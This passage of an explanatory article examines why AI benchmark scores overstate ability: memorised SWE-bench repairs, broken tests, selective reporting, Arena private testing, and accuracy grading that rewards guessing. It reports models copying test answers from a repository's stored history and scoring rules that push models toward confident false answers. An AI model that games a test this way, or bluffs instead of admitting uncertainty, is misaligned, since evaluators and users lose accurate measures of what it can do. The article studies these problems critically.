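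A strong model often failed these 138 problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, only three points above the record at the time. To score higher, a model would have to solve problems for which a correct repair may not pass.

### When a model remembers the repair

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was a Django problem whose tests require a parameter named exactly `edit_only`, although the description does not explicitly ask for it. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour, and included the parameter.

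A programmer who doesn't know what the tests require could write a sensible repair and still fail. Memory therefore helps especially on faulty problems, because it supplies the missing details. Faulty tests and contamination also make each other worse. As models solve more of the fair problems, more of the remaining difference between their scores can come from remembering what the faulty ones require.

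To see how extensive this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the problem's description, the original fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much new detail each reply contained, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

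All three models reproduced some original repairs or exact details of the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 gave the exact new condition for a Django login function after a short hint. Gemini produced most of a problem's description and the repair, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID number. OpenAI published examples but no count, so we know that leakage happened but not how common it was.

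Its example from Claude Opus 4.5 shows that the model remembered old code from Astropy, an astronomy library, but not that it remembered the repair. The model quoted several lines of the code and a comment word for word. The repair only deleted those lines, and GPT-5's question had already described what the change was meant to stop.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, later tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the same Astropy problem and two of OpenAI's Django examples. The model attempted each problem five times, starting fresh each time and seeing only the issue. For each Django problem, it wrote the same change every time without analysing the problem first, and the changes worked when Song applied them to the code. For the Astropy problem, it analysed the fault first, and its repairs varied. Song therefore considered the earlier suspicion about Astropy a false alarm.

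Identical answers can also occur because an easy bug has one obvious fix, so they don't prove memorization either. Most systems on public leaderboards failed Song's comparison problems, so the answers to those problems might have varied more because the problems were harder. With only nine problems, the experiment cannot show whether memorization or difficulty explains the difference. Still, it is hard for a model to write a change that fits a file it has not been shown unless it remembers the file.

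### Disguising the code

A model that remembers a repair might have solved the problem without it, so knowing that it remembers does not show how many points contamination adds to its score. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured the effect by disguising the software (*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, 2026). Their system, SchrodingerRepo, rewords the issue, renames files and functions, reorders the parts of each relevant file, and rewrites the code near the fault so that it looks different but behaves identically.

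The renaming is consistent throughout a project. If `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. The system translates the model's commands back into the original names, so they run on the real software. Chen and colleagues checked that the reordered and rewritten versions still contained the fault and otherwise passed the same tests.

| Model | Original code | New names only | All four changes |
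|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

The losses ranged from 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini had the largest loss, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. On the full benchmark, the largest loss was 11.2 points.

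Rewording the issue made almost no difference, so paraphrasing a leaked question is a poor way to repair a programming test. Changing names in the code caused most of the drop in performance. In the original version of one Django problem, the model searched for a familiar function name and found the right file almost immediately. In the disguised version, it had to explore the project first and took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

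The disguise might make any problem harder, because names help even in an unfamiliar project. `QuerySet` suggests what the code does, while `LedgerSuite` is misleading. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that were newer than the model. It solved 17.27% of them both with the original code and with the disguise.

That result supports the idea that familiarity caused the losses, but it comes from one model and 19 solved problems. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes under the disguise. A similar loss on the newer problems would have meant solving 14 or 15 instead of 19, a difference small enough that random variation could have masked it.

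Even if familiarity explains the whole loss, the model may be familiar with the project rather than the test. Renaming everything in Django would also slow down a programmer who had worked with it for years. SchrodingerRepo measures how much a model depends on knowing a particular project, which includes remembered repairs but also knowledge that is useful to Django users.

### Using the history of the code

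BenchChecker tries to single out the repairs themselves. Wu and colleagues note that developers usually collect training code by taking a recent copy of each project, which already contains the repairs made in earlier years. In The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, they found all 12 SWE-bench projects and 78.9% of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Training a model on that collection therefore includes most of the benchmark's answers, even if nobody added the benchmark itself.

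Their method has two stages. They first test whether a model knows a project at all, by looking for passages that occur repeatedly in it and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. The model sees the text leading up to the word and has to supply it. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability *P*₀, the chance of at least *k* successes in *n* independent tries is

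$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

Suppose *P*₀ is 10% and the model gets 6 words right out of 20. The formula gives about 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The actual method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

In the second stage, Wu and colleagues count a problem as contaminated if its repair was still in the project's public code when the model's training data ended. On three models with known training data, the full method separated contaminated from clean problems with an AUC of around 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

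A new project may contain a lot of code that a model has already read, which undermines the common assumption that models haven't seen the material in new tests. To see how often the first stage gave false alarms, Wu and colleagues added projects created after the training data ended. The first stage still flagged some of them, and 90.3% of those false alarms happened because programmers had reused older code. One Java project, for example, contained standard code from Spring, a popular set of tools, including the rare name `AuthorizationScope`.

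For submissions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the method classifies between 128 and 174 of the 500 problems as clean, depending on the model. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved 22.4% of all the problems and 12.9% of the clean ones, a relative drop of 42.5%. For models from 2025, the relative drop was between 5.2% and 14.7%. For example, the best submission with Claude 4 solved 76.8% of all the problems and 70.1% of the clean ones.

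Part of this smaller fall may have causes other than memory. Most of the repairs are older than the models, so the clean problems are mostly ones where programmers later removed or rewrote the repaired code. The clean set also has a larger share of hard problems. For Claude 4, 14% of the clean problems would take a person one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. Among problems that would take 15 minutes to an hour, Claude 4's score fell by only 2.4%.

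Wu and colleagues emphasise that the top ten submissions all lost more than 20% on the one-to-four-hour problems, but that result rests on very few cases. Claude 4 solved 14 of 42 such problems in the full set and 6 of 25 in the clean set, so two more successes in the clean set would almost have closed the gap. The stronger finding is that better models generally lost less, so the leaderboard still reflected real progress despite the leaks.

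### Deliberate, careless or unavoidable?

None of these methods reveals how the answers got into the training data. One developer might add the SWE-bench answers on purpose, another might forget to filter them out, and a third might remove every copy of the benchmark but keep the current version of Django, which now includes one of the repairs. All three developers' models could reproduce that repair.

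Gemini's answer from an identification number is weaker evidence that the benchmark itself leaked than it appears. SWE-bench makes these numbers from the project name and pull request number, so Gemini could have learned the connection from GitHub. BenchChecker does not settle whether the benchmark leaked either, because its second stage uses only the code's public history. A model completing a canary string would show that marked files had reached its training data, but not whether anyone had put them there deliberately.

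OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers password-protect their files and that developers filter strictly for canary strings. These measures would reduce careless copying, but excluding the original projects would make coding models less useful to customers, who want them to know Django and its release notes. An investigator would need a developer's training data and filtering records to find out which explanation applies to a particular model, and leading developers rarely share them.

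### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test by Scale AI with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had also checked models for memorisation of SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder signs than for Verified. No model produced a complete original repair word for word.

The tests also had faults. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported on 100 randomly chosen problems that its author had checked with help from Claude. Many of the tests hardly examined the function they were supposed to check, and others required a wrong answer. In one project, an "is not one of" rule should return true for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the test passes only if it returns false. The benchmark's copy of the test dates from when the project itself had the rule wrong.

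In May 2026 the company Datacurve compared SWE-bench Pro with its own new benchmark, DeepSWE. It had a language model judge attempts at 30 random tasks from each, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve reported rates of 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE, but it had an obvious interest in the comparison.

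Later work suggests that Datacurve overrated its own test. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write extra tests for solutions that had already passed, and kept only the tests that the original solution also passed. It found that some passing solutions broke the task's requirements on DeepSWE too. Across five benchmarks, including DeepSWE, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, 34.4% of passing solutions broke a requirement.

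OpenAI eventually withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty.

Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That score means the model solved 587 tasks. The agents and researcher had called 200 tasks broken, which left only 531 others, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that check too little can't explain all of those passes, because the same review found that fault in only about 30 tasks. The model must have passed the rest by correctly guessing missing details, remembering repairs or finding answers during the test.

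The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied test answers from a project's stored history of changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026 for that reason and replaced it with DeepSWE. The switch raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points and moved it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

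Some researchers still use SWE-bench Pro. *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses 618 of its tasks, having removed 113 for which public audits gave specific evidence of a fault. OpenAI rejected far more than 113, so some tasks it considers broken probably remain. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

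Programming benchmarks increasingly use tasks written specially for them, although the software the tasks are based on is usually still public. Scale AI took this approach in *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026). A comparison of models' answers with the reference solutions covered two kinds of task and found no clear evidence of leakage in either. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 new tasks, 76 of which remain private.

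## How much do repeated testing and selective reporting inflate results?

A score can be too high even if none of the test questions leaked. If a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, that result is probably partly due to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Developers also choose the test conditions and which results to publish, and some have access to test material that their rivals lack.

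### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each would answer 80% of an endless supply of similar questions correctly. The developer gives all ten a test of 500 questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between one version's score and its true accuracy, is about 1.8 percentage points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}}\approx 0.018$$

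If the ten errors were independent, the best score would be 1.54 standard errors too high on average, or about 2.8 points. The developer would typically publish a score of almost 83% for a version that is no better than the other nine.

In reality, all ten versions answer the same questions. An easy set raises all their scores together, so it doesn't help any version stand out. Versions of one model also tend to fail on the same questions. Only the luck that differs between versions can affect which one is chosen, and if their scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the average excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*).

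Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in 12 families of related open-weight models. The median was about 0.71, which would cut the excess almost in half:

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess if errors are independent | Average excess at a correlation of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
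| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |

The right correlation depends on how a leaderboard calculates its scores. In a family of five fine-tuned Qwen models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from MMLU and GSM8K, but only 0.46 when they weighted the two benchmarks equally. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, compared with MMLU's 14,042, and caused about 91% of the random variation in the equally weighted score. The models agreed much less on GSM8K than on MMLU.

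Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculated how many hidden attempts it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. They examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open-weight models. Only three passed an ordinary significance test, even assuming that no developer had tried more than one version. One of the three was the top model's lead, which, under the simplest assumptions, would still be convincing after 13 to 17 hidden attempts, but not after 27.

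### Arena and its private tests

Yang and Chen chose 27 because Meta had tested that many versions on Arena, a website previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor to Arena enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple count of wins would favour models that faced weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a positive strength *π* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

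$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

The calculation finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then converts them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes that aren't ties, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They acknowledge that most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They found that Arena let developers test unreleased versions under false names without publishing all the scores. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

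The researchers couldn't calculate how much Meta gained because they couldn't see the private scores. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' ratings were within each other's margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can keep the higher of two ratings benefits from random differences between them.

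The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and they report in one passage that testing ten versions gains about 100 points, but in another that testing twenty gains about 50. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, a value the researchers chose. It estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raises a rating by about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

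LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes in even contests, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 ratings would be about 14 points too high on average. Different visitors judge each version with different prompts, so shared questions do little to reduce this inflation. An 11-point advantage would turn an even contest into one that the model wins 51.6% of the time. That is a small advantage, but four models fell within the 17-point gap between the ratings of Cohere's identical copies.

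In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, by contrast, some versions really were stronger, so part of the gain came from finding a version that voters preferred. The Decoder reports that Arena's operators defend this use of private testing, arguing that it is good to help models suit the preferences of millions of people. Singh and colleagues object that few developers used private testing. Their simulation shows how a developer whose models are weaker on average can overtake a stronger rival by testing several versions while the rival submits only one.

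LMArena replies that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer may use it. It says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for developers such as OpenAI and xAI. Cohere submitted some of those models for the experiment by Singh and colleagues, who say Cohere had never tested privately before.

### Who receives the votes and prompts

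Developers also receive data from Arena that they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a small company. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

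A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model another company hosts could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Past prompts are useful because some recur, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

To measure how much training on Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy received the same amount of training but a different share of examples from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts collected from Arena. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

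| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. This is another case of training on the test task, and the gain was specific to Arena's kind of prompt. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's Arena rating would rise as much. The objection is fair, since a model judge may reward things that people don't. But ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's, so training on the data would probably raise a model's Arena rating somewhat too.

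The dispute over how much exposure open models get is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues reported that fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the trained parameters, received 8.9% of the data. LMArena answered that open models had 40.9%, but it included open-weight models such as Llama. Adding the researchers' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models gives 38.6%.

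### The Llama 4 that users could not download

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this confused users, who thought it was worse than models ranked below it. The Arena version was slightly different from the one users had, and Meta had "optimized" the Arena version "for conversationality".

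Arena confirmed this in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The ranked model was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made that clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to rank the downloadable version.

Collecting more votes could not have solved this problem. It would have made the experimental model's rating more precise, but the public would still have had a different model.

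Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, lets a developer offer a model on Arena up to two weeks before wider release. The developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. A model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until it receives enough new votes. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired from its contests.

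New votes reduce the effect of luck in private testing, but they don't remove the advantage of having chosen the version that voters liked best. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting each developer to a published number of private versions, for example three at a time, and publishing every score, but Arena adopted neither idea. Developers can still test as many versions as Arena's system can handle and withdraw a version before its rating settles. Arena also still gives them conversations from those tests to improve their models.

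### Same model, different score

Developers can move a score much further by changing the conditions of the test. Four of them released models in the first week of September 2026, and Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared their launch announcements. Two of the announcements gave very different scores for the same older models on tests of AI agents:

| Test and model | Anthropic's announcement | Meta's announcement |
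|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Marie attributes gaps this large to differences in the test's version, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring. Meta gave both rival models much higher scores on AutomationBench than Anthropic did, so Meta wasn't simply making competitors look bad. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol in both announcements, by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other.

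Developers copied many of the figures in their announcements. Google took the OSWorld score for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and OpenAI's table repeated whole rows of Anthropic's numbers. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the source is clear and the conditions match. The comparison becomes unfair when a developer runs its new model with the latest harness and the most reasoning, but quotes an old score that a rival obtained with an older harness or less reasoning.

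The harness alone can have a large effect on a model's score, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. In a less extreme case, Marie notes that SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without any change to the model.

Extra attempts make a model more likely to solve a problem, even if it is unreliable. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the best score from a single run was then 29%, but that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by at least one model. The 57% figure is useful for guessing what future models may do, but a customer who asks a question once should expect a success rate closer to 29%.

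Developers can also raise a score by letting a model reason for longer. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a great deal of computation for each answer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the version that achieved this score used more computation than the one OpenAI later released, which scored lower in Epoch's own test.

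Finally, developers choose which test results to publish. If two equally good models take the same twenty tests, each will come out ahead on about ten. Either developer could then publish only its wins without misreporting a single score.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI's o3 result also raised the question of who had seen the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI receives all of these problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch can test any company's models on the benchmark but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI can study problems that its rivals cannot see.

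Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the funding but did not explain who owned the problems or had access to them. Epoch has since said that it should have been more open with contributors.

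In a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used them to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders cannot check either assurance. An agreement not to train on the problems would also still allow OpenAI to use them to compare trial versions of a model, find its weak subjects or adjust the harness.

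GPT-5.4 Pro's results on Tier 4 of FrontierMath give no sign that OpenAI benefited from its exclusive access to part of the benchmark, although there were too few problems to rule out a small advantage. Epoch AI still gives OpenAI this access.

### Why reusing tests did less harm than expected

Statistical theory suggests that years of repeated use should have greatly inflated scores on public tests, so researchers built new test sets to check whether it had.

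In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) built a new test set for SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, by following the original procedure. He then ran models from the leaderboard on it and found no sign that they had become overfitted to the old questions, even though those questions had been heavily reused for years.

Other researchers had reached similar conclusions with ImageNet and with Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set, models scored lower than on the original but stayed in largely the same order. Kaggle is useful for such a study because contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition but are ranked at the end on a hidden part.

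A drop in scores on new questions doesn't prove overfitting by itself, since the new questions may be harder. Overfitting should most hurt the models whose developers made the most adjustments. Miller instead found large, fairly uniform drops across models when he tested them on SQuAD-style questions from sources other than Wikipedia. A model's score on the original test predicted its score on the new ones very closely.

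Miller also offers a reason why reuse did so little harm. Image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, and he proved that this similarity protects a test against overfitting. The same protection applies to the ten versions in the earlier example.

### Does this still hold for language models?

The older studies did not cover today's language models, whose developers compete over much smaller differences. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 current leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, they had results for 173 entries on all 500 tasks. They drew a random sample of about 270 tasks, ranked the entries on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. They repeated this 5,000 times, then scaled the average excess down to suit a test of 500 tasks.

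The two entries tied for first place scored 79.2%, which the researchers estimated was 0.9 points too high. That error is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's record in 2025. In the sampling, the third-place entry also came first almost as often as either leader, and the researchers could not clearly separate the top 13 entries.

The estimated excess on the other leaderboards ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test with only 50 tasks and 81 models. As a check, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. On average, the winner's score was 2.38 points too high before their correction and 0.73 points too high after it. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks, which is expensive when each task is a long programming job.

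These estimates cover only luck with the questions, not the effects of unpublished attempts, leaked answers or a favourable harness. Much of the older finding still holds. The 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified fell into 15 distinguishable groups, so the leaderboard could still separate strong entries from weak ones, but it was much less reliable for identifying the best of the leading entries.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the search for a good prompt, which developers can repeat many times without retraining a model. The researchers tried different prompts with 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reporting the best prompt's score inflated results by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points over the study's reference value.

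Much of that gap probably reflects real differences between the prompts rather than luck. The reference value is an average over all the prompts that survived the search, weighted almost equally. A prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight. The best prompt can therefore score above the reference just by being better than the others.

In another calculation, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of luck more cleanly by picking the best prompt on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, then averaging the results over ten different splits. This lowered the reported scores by only 0.7 to 0.9 points on average. In one mathematics trial, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt and 21.4% with the best prompt. The split-half score was 21.1%, so most of the improvement was real, although the reference value of 19.3% would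 suggest that the search had been useless.

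## How do scoring rules and user votes change the way models answer?

The way a benchmark awards points can encourage bad behaviour in models even if no test questions leak and developers publish every result. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so answering "I don't know" never scores higher than making up an answer. On leaderboards based on user votes, long answers tend to do better, and flattering ones sometimes do, because people prefer them.

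Anyone can show that a scoring rule favours a habit by working out what a more cautious model would have scored. Showing that the rule caused the habit is much harder, because it requires training similar models under different rules or knowing how a developer used the scores.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

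Ordinary grading gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option multiple-choice test would score 60% if it left the rest blank, and about 70% if it guessed.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. Answering then earns an average of

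$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a confidence of 0.2 would earn 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so it should say "I don't know" and take the 0. Some human exams work in a similar way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

AI benchmarks rarely give models credit for admitting they don't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten that appear on influential leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers to real users' requests out of 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains factual errors, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, which probably includes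 "I don't know".

The count of nine somewhat overstates the problem, because one of the nine benchmarks, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, and a model has little reason to decline those. Tests of knowledge, however, clearly give models an incentive to guess.

### Two models with similar accuracy

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, makes the effect easy to see because it counts wrong answers and unanswered questions separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's small models on it. The last row below shows those results with 1 point deducted for each wrong answer.

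| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions with the penalty | −4 | −51 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. Accuracy also doesn't show how often models from different developers give false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks models about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama gave false descriptions of 30.0% of the entities, compared with 58.7% for Gemma, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

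The cautious GPT-5-mini got fewer questions right than o4-mini because it held back answers, not because it knew less. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running both models again, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. With the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. The instruction removed GPT-5-mini's caution, and its correct answers rose to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini's 20.2%. Its wrong answers also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%.

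The researchers also tried a way to reduce false answers in four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed.

| Model | Points per 100 questions, no penalty: without check → with check | Points per 100 questions, 1-point penalty: without check → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 |
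| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they counted errors. This is good evidence about what the scoring rules favour. The experiment involved no training, so it does not show that accuracy scores made these models guess.

### How much of the guessing comes from scoring?

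Models produce falsehoods even before benchmarks influence them. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every training text is true. A model that gives each possible statement a probability can be used to sort statements into "valid" and "invalid" by checking which probabilities exceed a threshold. If it sorts badly, it must also generate errors, at a rate at least roughly twice that of its sorting mistakes.

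Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, and a single mention in the training text is weak support. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will state false birthdays at least 20% of the time. This prediction assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the text. Pretraining encourages that match, but later training can change it.

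Kalai and colleagues also list other causes of hallucinations. Models copy mistakes from their training text and get questions unlike any they have seen. They also process tokens rather than letters, which is why DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. It argues that post-training could remove more of them, but that accuracy scores discourage developers from doing so.

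Scoring can have a more direct effect when a benchmark's rule becomes a training reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes how this works for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. A model makes eight attempts, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average, so the model becomes more likely to repeat it. The wrong answers and the "I don't know" are all 0.25 below, so training discourages them equally. If none of the eight attempts is right, every reward equals the average and training changes nothing.

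As evidence, the paper cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K's arithmetic problems made a model more likely to misuse or invent software tools. That result does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because Yin and colleagues saw the same problem when they had a model reason step by step instead of answering directly, with no new reward.

In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding models during training. In one, a model earned points only for correct answers. In the other, it also stated how confident it was and lost points if that confidence was too high or too low. The first reward made the models' stated confidence less accurate, while the second made it more accurate without lowering the share of correct answers. This shows that rewarding only correctness during training can make models overconfident. The comparison did not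 cover how often models decline to answer.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better scoring cannot solve the problem because a language model cannot detect when its statements lack support, and "I don't know" is just another phrase it learns to produce in certain contexts. Even if so, the phrase is useful when it appears at the right times. When GPT-5 checked its two answers against each other, its share of wrong answers fell by 30 percentage points and its share of right answers by only 7. Whether a model's answers agree evidently helps predict whether they are right.

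### Tests that charge for wrong answers

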